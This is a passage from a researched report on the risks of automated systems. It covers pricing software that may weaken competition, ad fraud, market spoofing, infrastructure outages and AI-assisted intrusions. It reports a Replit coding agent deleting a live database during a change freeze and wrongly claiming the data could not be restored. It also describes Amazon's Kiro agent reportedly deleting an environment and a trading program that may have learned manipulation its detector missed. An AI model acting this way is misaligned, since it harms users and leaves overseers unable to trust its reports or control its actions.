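If the software had simply helped stations understand their customers, a station without competitors should also have gained, and so should the only adopter among competing stations. Margins rose only where every competing station had the software, which suggests that it weakened competition. The study can't show how, because the researchers couldn't examine the software's workings. The programs may have learned to punish undercutting, or they may have followed fixed rules that happened to discourage it. *Algorithmic Pricing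 and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) considers another possibility, that a single software supplier acted as a hub for the stations that used it. The researchers knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any supplier or petrol brand.

### RealPage and shared data

The American case against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, centred on a hub of that kind. The Justice Department alleged that the software drew on confidential information from competing landlords, and that some of its features limited rent decreases and kept competitors' prices aligned. RealPage also allegedly hosted meetings where landlords exchanged sensitive information. North Carolina's attorney general, who sued six property managers, alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham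 areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

In Calvano's experiments, the programs belonged to separate firms, and each learned from prices that anyone could see. In the RealPage case, people signed contracts to share private data with a supplier that also served their competitors. The software didn't have to discover collusion by trial and error, and the contracts and meetings gave investigators evidence. Programs that learn separately may leave no such evidence, which is a problem for competition law that looks for an agreement.

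RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026. The company paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. It may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, and it may train its models on that data only if the data is at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent decreases, and a court-appointed monitor will check that it complies. Old data can still help a model learn how the season or the size of a flat affects rent, but it reveals much less about competitors' current rents.

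Renters brought a separate class action against RealPage and dozens of landlords. *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal judge gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million. They cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling defendants denied wrongdoing, and the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group), states that the court had not decided who was right. The payments therefore don't measure how much the software raised rents.

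Common Dreams quotes a critic who called the federal settlement a sham because landlords can fix prices with public data too. A ban on sharing confidential data addresses the conduct the government alleged, but it would not have affected Calvano's programs, which needed only each other's last price.

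## Can false signals mislead ad systems and trading programs?

Pricing programs can keep prices high by watching what their rivals charge, because those prices are real offers. Other signals are easier to fake. An ad system counts clicks as a proxy for interested people, and a trading program may treat many buy orders as a proxy for demand. Someone who can produce clicks or orders without real interest or demand can influence how the program spends its money. This is profitable when faking the signal costs less than the program's response is worth to the person faking it.

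### Visitors who don't exist

Websites usually earn more from an ad when more people see it or click on it, so a dishonest site owner gains from software that imitates visitors. The advertiser pays for views and clicks that didn't come from people, and has less left to spend on honest sites.

Aleksandr Zhukov ran an ad fraud scheme, later known as Methbot, from September 2014 to December 2016. His company claimed to place ads, mostly videos, on other firms' websites. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*, he instead rented more than 2,000 servers and programmed them to pose as people at home and load the ads on blank pages. He falsely labeled the pages with the names of more than 6,000 publishers, including The New York Times. Companies paid over $7 million for ads that nobody saw. The victims included Nestle Purina and a children's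 hospital in Texas, according to AdExchanger's *Conviction of Russian Ad Fraudster Sets Precedent*. A jury convicted Zhukov in 2021.

The original indictment described a second scheme, 3ve. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*, prosecutors alleged that 3ve loaded ads in hidden browsers on more than 1.7 million infected computers without their owners' knowledge, and that it cost businesses over $29 million. Each scheme faked billions of views, so a typical Methbot view brought in less than a cent. As with Meta's scam ads, few payments were large enough to worry the companies that made them.

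### Why a bidding system buys more of them

Many advertisers let software decide where to spend their budget. Suppose a shop has $1,000 to divide between two sites that both charge $5 per thousand showings. On the real site, 1% of visitors click the ad and 5% of those who click buy something. On the fake site, software clicks the ad 4% of the time it is shown and never buys anything.

| Share of budget spent on the fake site | Clicks | Cost per click | Sales |
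|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 50 cents | 100 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 20 cents | 50 |
| 90% | 7,400 | 13.5 cents | 10 |

Software that learns to get the most clicks for the money will move a shop's ad budget to a fake site, and the shop's reports will show the cost per click falling as it does so. Scoring the software on sales would move the budget back, because faking a purchase costs real money. But some advertisers want newsletter sign-ups or completed forms, which cost much less to fake, and others make too few sales for the software to learn from.

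The example shows what such software would do if nothing filtered out the fake clicks. The Methbot case proved that advertisers paid for fake views, but it did not prove that their bidding software had learned to target them.

### How much of the traffic is fake?

Nobody has a good total for ad fraud. *Is This the "3ve" of the Digital Ad Fraud Age?*, a note on the indictment by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that experts put the theft in 2017 at $6.5 billion to $65 billion, or 3% to 31% of the $209 billion spent on digital ads. The two prosecuted schemes took about $36 million over four years, less than 1% of even the lowest estimate for 2017 alone. Some gap is to be expected because successful fraud looks like ordinary traffic, but firms that sell fraud detection also have a reason to guess high.

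*FP-Agent* (2026) cites an estimate that bots produced 51% of all web traffic in 2024. That estimate includes programs that index pages for search engines, and a bot's visit to a page doesn't necessarily trigger a paid ad. The paper studies AI agents that operate a web browser, and warns that their ability to reason could make attacks more sophisticated.

There is little agreement on how such agents respond to ads. *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (2025) cites an experiment in which agents without good ways of spotting ads clicked on deceptive pop-ups 86% of the time. It also cites an industry analysis concluding that agents often skip sponsored listings and banners. Both could be right, because a pop-up built to trick an agent is very different from an ordinary banner. Neither finding shows how much advertisers now pay for agents' clicks.

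Some of those clicks are worth paying for. If a customer sends an agent to buy a coat, the agent's click on a coat ad may lead to a sale. An ad system would miss that customer if it ignored all visits by software, but counting them all would mean paying for fake clicks.

### Orders that nobody means to fill

Traders can fake demand too. An exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of offers to buy and sell at given prices. *Spoofing* means placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before anyone can trade against it, usually to give a false impression of supply or demand. Spoofing is illegal in US futures markets. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020 alone, including a record settlement of $920 million (Byrd, 2022, *Learning Not to Spoof*).

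Suppose traders are offering to buy 500 shares at $10.00 and to sell 500 at $10.01. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measure the tilt of the book as:

tilt = (shares wanted − shares offered) ÷ (shares wanted + shares offered)

Here the tilt is 0. A spoofer who owns 300 of the shares on offer now adds an order to buy 2,000 at $10.00. The tilt jumps to (2,500 − 500) ÷ 3,000, or 0.67. Other traders take this as a sign that the price will rise and buy at $10.01. The spoofer, who never meant to buy, sells the 300 shares and cancels the order for 2,000. If the price slips back to $10.00, the buyers have lost a cent a share.

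Traders respond to the tilt. Cartea and colleagues measured how often, in April 2023, Nasdaq received orders to buy Apple shares immediately at the best available price. The last column is that rate multiplied by the average order size.

| Order book | Buy orders per second | Average size | Shares per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly sellers (tilt below −1/3) | 0.060 | 146 | 8.7 |
| Roughly balanced | 0.176 | 111 | 19.6 |
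| Mostly buyers (tilt above 1/3) | 0.525 | 62 | 32.7 |

Buying was about two-thirds heavier when the order book was full of buyers than when it was balanced. Much of the difference probably reflected real news that drew in both kinds of order, so a fake order would have less effect than the table suggests. A study of the Korea Exchange, cited by Cartea and colleagues, provides direct evidence that spoofing works. It used records that identified each trader and found that spoofers made substantial extra profits.

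### False news

A false report can mislead both people and programs that read headlines. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. Within minutes, US share indexes fell by about 1% and then recovered as denials spread.

On 22 May 2023, a fake photograph of smoke near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on Twitter. Bloomberg Law's *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (2023) reports that the S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% just after 10 a.m. and quickly rebounded once the image was reported to be a hoax. Punching Up's *A fake burning Pentagon shows AI's potential* (2023) reports a smaller drop, from 0.02% up at 10:06 a.m. to 0.15% down three minutes later. Snopes says only that the image may have caused the dip, which is sensible because the index moves that much on many ordinary days.

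The 2013 hoax included no picture, yet it moved the market several times as far as the Pentagon image did. It came from the account of a news agency that traders trusted, whereas the Pentagon image first appeared on an individual's Facebook page. A trusted account seems to have mattered more than a realistic image, though two cases are too few to settle this. The index figures don't separate sales by programs from sales by people who panicked.

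Convictions and settlements show that people manipulate automated buyers on purpose. The evidence that AI has made them better at it is much weaker. Zhukov's servers followed a script, and a spoofer needs only a large order. The Pentagon image apparently came from an AI tool, but its effect was small and brief, and whoever made it may not have been thinking about share prices.

### Can a program learn to spoof from profit alone?

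A program might also learn to manipulate a market without anyone intending it to. Early work didn't test this. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) modelled spoofers as learning programs, but the manipulative actions were already among their options.

Byrd simulated a stock market with 1,010 traders, ten of which were fast programs that predicted price moves from the order book. Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and used its behaviour to train a detector, which scored any run of 20 actions from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). A Q-learning program, the kind used in the pricing experiments, then learned to trade for profit alongside these traders. One version could only buy, sell or wait. Another could also place bids slightly below the market price and cancel them. In a third version, Byrd reduced the reward for a profitable trade when the detector's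 score was high.

| Learning program | Average detector score | Average daily profit | Average daily result for the fast traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy, sell or wait | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Can also place and cancel bids | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| The same, with reduced rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |

The second program learned to spoof, at least by the detector's standard, though Byrd hadn't written spoofing into its reward. But Byrd's design made this fairly easy. The list of actions came close to step-by-step instructions for spoofing, and Byrd had already checked that a hand-written spoofing program could profit. Byrd also set the size of the bids, so the program didn't have to discover that large ones work best. The fast traders kept relying on the order book however much they lost, while a real firm would have changed its software or stopped trading.

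Byrd concludes that the third program made a good profit without learning to spoof. The last column makes that less certain, because the fast traders still lost nearly 50 times as much to the third program as to the one that couldn't place bids. The third program may have found a legitimate way to beat them, or it may have learned a form of spoofing that the detector missed. Byrd concedes that this kind of training can only discourage behaviour that the detector recognises.

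Cartea and colleagues avoid some of these problems by working out the best possible strategy for a *market maker* instead of studying one particular program. A market maker is a firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell and earns the gap between the two prices. Any program that learns the best strategy will spoof if that strategy includes spoofing. None of the program's available actions is manipulative in itself, so spoofing can arise only from the order in which it takes them. For every Nasdaq stock they examined, spoofing was part of the best strategy at some level of risk tolerance. It was more common when the firm was more willing to hold unwanted shares for a while, and less common when the gap between buying and selling prices was narrow.

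This is a mathematical result about an ideal learner, and a real program may never find the best strategy. Cartea and colleagues also count as spoofing some cases in which the market maker wants the large order to go through because it expects to resell the shares quickly. Those cases hardly fit a law about orders that the trader intends to cancel, and it is also difficult to prove what a program intended.

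### Moving the price with real trades

In a *pump-and-dump*, a trader buys steadily to push the price up and then sells everything. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained a program in a simulated market where this can be profitable. An order for *v* shares moves the price permanently by θ × v^0.1, where θ is a small constant, so many small orders move it much further than one large order for the same total. Buying one share 20 times raises the price by 20θ, while selling 20 shares at once lowers it by only about 1.35θ. A large sale also gets a worse price when it is made, which limits the trader's profit.

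The program learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last step. Over 1,000 test runs, it made a small but statistically significant profit when prices were fairly calm. The researchers also tried a level of random price movement more than five times higher, which they estimated from Microsoft's shares. At that level, no method made a significant profit, including two that had complete knowledge of how the simulated market worked.

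The training reward may also explain part of what the program learned. The reward gave credit for every purchase at the current price, and the rules required the program to end with no shares. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of that credit, the program sold first and bought at the end. It had therefore bought first because of how they wrote the reward, and it may not have learned on its own that moving the price was profitable.

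The evidence for unprompted manipulation therefore comes from models and simulations. In her 2025 speech, Cook called the work by Cartea and colleagues theoretical, and Barr warned in Milan, according to CNA, only that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets. Still, the simulations show that a firm can't rule out manipulation just because it never told its software to do it. Cook also said that the major trading platforms are rapidly adopting machine learning to detect manipulation. That should help against people who spoof in familiar ways, but Byrd's third program suggests that a firm that trains its software against a detector shouldn't treat a low score from that detector as proof that the software doesn't manipulate the market.

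## Can automation disrupt power, computing and transport by accident?

Automated systems can fail by accident, not only when spoofers or hoaxers mislead them. When such a system runs a cloud service, a taxi fleet or part of a power grid, its failure can hurt people who have never dealt with its owner. Deliberate break-ins, including those by AI agents, are a separate problem.

### Why small faults spread

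Engineers call two parts of a system *tightly coupled* when a failure in one quickly reaches the other. A restaurant that relies on a delivery every morning has to close if one is missed, but a week's food in the freezer would keep it open. Much infrastructure has little in reserve because spare capacity costs money and sits idle most of the time.

One fault at a shared supplier can cause otherwise unconnected organisations to fail on the same day, as can happen with funds that use the same trading model.

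Automation can also finish a harmful action before anyone has looked at it. Suppose a program updates 1,000 servers a minute, and an engineer needs ten minutes to notice a fault and stop it. By then 10,000 servers have the fault. A ten-minute pause after the first 100 would limit the damage to those 100, but it would delay every good update.

When automation stops, people have to take over. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with Australian and other allied agencies, warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills to do so.

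### Two outages without AI

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to Windows computers running Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the main fault was a mismatch in the number of inputs that different parts of the software were built to handle. This led Falcon to try to read memory it should not have accessed. Because Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

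CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. This did little to help computers that had already crashed, many of which kept restarting and crashing. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

Microsoft estimated that the crash affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. But many of them belonged to organisations that other people depend on. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that television stations went off the air, hospitals cancelled appointments and air travel was disrupted. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of those 8.5 million computers and checked for problems,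 about 85,000 would have crashed. Security firms have a reason to release updates quickly, because a computer without the latest one may be open to a new attack.

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, began with two programs performing their normal tasks. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program regularly writes lists of network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Three copies of a second program install the lists, so updates can continue if one copy fails.

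On the night of 19 October 2025, one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but before it installed the list, another copy installed a later one. The slow copy then overwrote the later list with its old one. The faster copy deleted old lists in a routine clean-up, including the one that had just gone into use. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia became blank, and the automation couldn't repair it.

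Engineers found the fault within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption continued for almost 12 more hours. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the system that tracks AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It now tried to reconnect to them all, but there were so many requests that they expired before it could finish them and had to be queued again. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited new requests and restarted parts of the system.

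That left a backlog of network settings for newly started machines. Automatic health checks tested some of these machines before their settings had arrived, marked them as faulty and took working capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by turning off part of the automation. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that the whole disruption lasted over 15 hours and lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected.

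AWS attributes the disruption to a timing error in conventional software, and no part of it to AI. Neither a more sophisticated program nor a simpler one would necessarily have avoided the error. Doing without the automation isn't realistic, because DynamoDB alone has hundreds of thousands of address records that need frequent updates, and the same automation routinely handles hardware failures that customers never notice.

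### Coding agents that can change live systems

AI was much more directly involved when coding agents deleted data. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit. It deleted data from his live database, although he had asked for a freeze on changes.

LatestLY reproduces posts by both Lemkin and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, and neither disputes that the agent deleted the data. The agent also wrote that the data was impossible to restore, but Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the agent might have made up the answer or not known what recovery tools it had. If he had believed it, the loss could have become permanent.

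Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit began to separate test databases from live ones automatically and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. NDTV reports that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund. The AI caused the deletion in the ordinary sense, since nobody had told it to delete the data. But it could do so only because Replit had given it access to the live database.

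AWS and the press disagree about a similar case. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AWS system had been down for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to it. According to The Decoder, the newspaper's four sources said the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said that no customer had contacted the company about it. The Stack quotes Amazon as saying that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times also reported a second incident, but an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Too little is public to say what went wrong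 in that case.

On the public evidence, AI contributed to the December outage. The two accounts of it are more compatible than their tone suggests. Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro made the change, but argues that any tool or person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. That is true, though an experienced engineer would presumably be less likely to fix a live system by deleting it. Neither side has published how many changes agents and people each make and how many of them go wrong, so the public can't tell whether agents make such mistakes more often.

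Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to live systems. This review reduces the speed that makes a coding agent attractive, and it works only if the reviewer has time to read what the agent proposes. Both incidents were far smaller than the October outage, when ordinary software disabled services that millions of people use.

### When a whole taxi fleet stops

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation helped to black out about a third of San Francisco. The power failures affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and some residents had no electricity for more than 24 hours. Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road.

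Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes send requests to remote workers to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the blackout, and that the blackout caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

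At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that about 70 people at a time handle such requests for its global fleet. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 people can answer 140 a minute. If 700 requests arrive over an hour, or about 12 a minute, hardly any car has to wait. But if all 700 arrive at once, the last car waits five minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. Other cars then can't get past, and some of them may need help too.

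CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* lists 63 reported cases of cars stopped in junctions, less than one for every hundred dark junctions the cars crossed. The true number may be higher. Waymo's lawyer had earlier refused to reveal the number, calling it a trade secret. The article also says the cars lost their mobile connection, which Waymo's own account doesn't mention.

City supervisor Bilal Mahmood said the stalled Waymo cars also got in the way of emergency vehicles trying to reach the burning substation, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo response during storms topic of San Francisco hearing* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and that one caller was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo admitted that it had performed badly, and said it had since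 updated the cars' software and opened a permanent line for large emergencies.

The fire caused the blackout, and the dark signals would have snarled traffic even if every car had had a human driver. The automated cars made it worse because they all depended on the same small group of remote workers. A legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing them may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is hard for a system that treats each car as if it were alone on the road.

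Something similar happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, but without a blackout, when driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the road. Police began receiving calls at about 8:57 p.m., according to Zhang (2026), *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that more than 100 taxis halted, some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system malfunction". Some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours, according to local media cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

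The police did not say which system had failed. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a July article on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud service, but gives no source. According to the article, the cars then followed their "minimal risk" routine, which was to stop where they were. If so, the fault may have had nothing to do with how well the AI could drive. The article also describes a draft national standard that would require cars to handle a lost connection by themselves. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China let robotaxis operate again in July after a suspension of several months.

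San Francisco had more trouble on 4 July 2026, when over 100,000 people came to watch the fireworks. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that Waymo cars had caused much of the gridlock, and that the manual override for emergency crews reportedly hadn't worked as designed. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and is working with officials on what it has learned. The city's transit agency also apologised for its own failures that night, so the cars were probably not the only reason people couldn't get home.

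These stoppages have to be weighed against the cars' safety on ordinary days. Waymo's cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to be in a crash that causes serious injury, according to company data reported in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026). If the data are right, a city could have fewer injuries every week and still face a new danger on the rare day when the whole fleet stops in front of fire engines. An average crash rate wouldn't reveal that danger until such a day came.

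### Data centres that leave the grid together

AI's electricity use also affects infrastructure. Large data centres can strain a grid by drawing too much power or, less obviously, by suddenly stopping.

A power grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match demand from second to second. When demand suddenly drops, generators produce more than anyone is using, and the surplus makes them spin faster. Their speed sets the grid's frequency, which in North America should be 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). In the first moments:

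rise in frequency per second = 60 × (demand lost ÷ total demand) ÷ 2H

Here H is the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning machines could supply the whole grid. With H at 5, some invented grids would respond like this:

| Total demand (MW) | Demand lost (MW) | Share lost | Initial rise per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1,500 | 0.3% | 0.018 Hz |
| 100,000 | 1,500 | 1.5% | 0.09 Hz |
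| 20,000 | 1,500 | 7.5% | 0.45 Hz |
| 20,000 | 3,800 | 19% | 1.14 Hz |

Generators have controls that reduce their output when they speed up, so the frequency soon rises more slowly. But if it rises too far, generators switch off to prevent damage, which can turn a surplus of power into a shortage. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines, and the higher voltage can damage equipment.

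On 10 July 2024, a grid in the eastern United States suddenly lost about 1,500 MW of demand. According to the *Incident Review* by NERC, the regulator responsible for the reliability of North America's grid, a protective device failed on a high-voltage line at about 7 p.m. and caused a short circuit. Equipment at each end of the line automatically tried to reconnect it three times, in case the fault had cleared. It hadn't, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second.

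Data centres have batteries and generators to cover these dips, and many also have equipment that counts them. After three dips within a minute, a data centre typically switches to its own power and stays on it until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and at that point about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. The equipment on the line and in the data centres had worked as intended, but nobody had designed the two to work together.

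The grid coped. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes, and operators brought the voltage down. NERC was concerned that grid planners, who had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, had not prepared for the loss of so many customers at once.

A bigger drop followed two years later. On 22 July 2026 a line failed in northern Virginia, and data centres using 2,970 MW switched to their own power. PJM, which runs the grid there and in much of the eastern US, says the resulting jump in voltage caused a second group, using 1,099 MW, to disconnect from the grid too. Selling in the flash crash had similarly led to more selling. Total demand fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability.

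In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, an AWS engineer who designs power systems for data centres, writing in a personal capacity, argues that no individual setting was wrong. Switching to batteries costs a data centre nothing, while losing power to its computers costs a great deal, so it makes sense to switch early. Power stations and grid operators bear the cost of the sudden swing in demand. The engineer also says that companies copied the same designs across sites, so the sites switch to batteries at the same time.

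Making data centres stay connected through a brief dip would reduce the problem, but some would need redesigned equipment that takes years to install. Six days before the July 2026 event, federal regulators ordered NERC to write the first binding standards for such customers by the end of the year. PJM expects the rules on staying connected in 2027.

NERC attributes the 2024 loss entirely to data centres but doesn't say how much of their work was AI. A data centre streaming films would have disconnected from the grid just as quickly with the same settings. AI contributes indirectly by increasing the number and size of data centres, which increases the amount of power that one faulty line can disconnect.

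### How much equipment does AI control?

*Operational technology* refers to the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. Much of it has run automatically on fixed rules for decades. According to CISA and its partners, AI has played a fairly limited role so far. Models that learn from data are mostly used to look for early signs of a fault, predict when a machine will need maintenance or advise the people in charge. Some newer controllers run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads locally. Companies typically use language models in their business offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

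The agencies advise owners to ask first whether an established method would do the job. If owners choose AI, they should test it away from live equipment, send data out to it without giving it permanent access back into their systems, and keep the ability to switch it off. The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can grow before operators notice it.

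Fault detection shows why it matters whether AI advises or acts. Suppose 10 of a water company's 1,000 pumps will fail next month. A model flags 9 of them, along with about 50 healthy pumps, or 5% of the healthy ones. If an inspection costs $500 and a breakdown costs $50,000, the company spends about $29,500 on inspections to prevent up to $450,000 of damage. The inspections are worth the money even though most of the alarms are false. But if the model automatically shut down every pump it flagged, it would stop about 50 healthy pumps along with the 9 failing ones. Real savings may be smaller, and CISA's guidance doesn't measure them. The 25% cut in downtime it mentions is a target in a fictional example.

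The guidance warns that false alarms can also distract operators and lead to further mistakes. Human approval is therefore a limited safeguard. Waymo's cars blocked junctions while waiting for people to respond. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human involvement would make the cars safer. It might prevent these delays, but it would also remove a check on a car that had misread a dark junction.

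CISA's guidance also calls for a fallback to conventional automation or manual control when AI fails, and each industry needs a different one. Shutting down may be safe for an overheating pump, but stopping a driverless taxi on an elevated ring road can be dangerous. A data centre that disconnects from the grid to protect itself shifts the problem to everyone still connected.

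## How far have AI systems gone in breaking into real systems?

Criminals and spies use AI to break into computer systems, whereas no attack was involved when the taxis stopped or the data centres left the grid. In 2026, some AI agents also entered other organisations' systems while working on tests set by their own developers.

### A water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of files from the campaign and asked Dragos, an industrial security firm, to examine those about the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to sort through the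 stolen information.

The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about the network. Claude identified a server that linked the offices to the utility's operational technology and rated it an important target. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it. Claude tried to get into the server but failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the operational technology by any other route.

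The harm was therefore stolen data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, the wider campaign exposed the personal data of millions of people.

The techniques were already public, and AI mainly made them faster to use. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program and kept revising it as parts failed. Dragos estimates that this cut days or weeks of work to hours, but it had no similar attacker without AI to compare. The firm says it doesn't see AI sabotaging infrastructure on its own in real attacks, and that current models add no new abilities specific to industrial equipment. That is a restrained conclusion from a company that sells monitoring for industrial networks. Its advice that owners need such monitoring as well as preventive measures serves its business, but may still be right.

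OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that the attacker had used other companies' models to carry out the campaign and GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise the stolen data. It has banned the accounts involved. It pointed out that legitimate security teams do the same kind of analysis, which makes this use hard for a developer to recognise.

### An espionage campaign run by a few people

The attacker in Monterrey stayed closely involved, but a group of spies had already delegated more of the work to Claude in September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

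Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work. Its report gives two examples of how the time was divided.

| Task | Claude | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and getting in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Taking data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

Someone who spends ten minutes on each job that takes Claude an hour can keep six going at once. A small team can therefore attempt more break-ins, even if each attempt is no more skilful than before.

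The 80–90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did, but people made the important decisions. They chose the targets, approved each move from scouting a system to breaking into it, and decided what data to keep. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes said passwords worked when they didn't, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic regards these false claims as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

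Nathan Hammer, who writes a newsletter on the subject based largely on official documents, objects that this is one company's account of its own product and that Anthropic published no technical evidence outsiders could use to check it. A developer benefits from appearing vigilant and from its model appearing powerful, but Anthropic also had to admit that spies had used its model successfully. Anthropic's report says information was stolen and mentions no physical damage, at the chemical manufacturers or anywhere else.

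Anthropic closed the spies' accounts, but a developer can do this only when the attacker uses a model the developer hosts. People can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computers without an account. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a recent open-weight model trailed the best models by four to seven months on its cyber tests. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

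Attackers can also combine models from different companies. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. These details come from the security company CrowdStrike.

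### American industrial controllers

Pumps, valves and motors are often controlled by a small, rugged computer called a *programmable logic controller*, or PLC. In August 2026 five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-written scripts against PLCs made by Siemens, and disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. Their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), lists water, energy, chemicals and food among the industries most often targeted.

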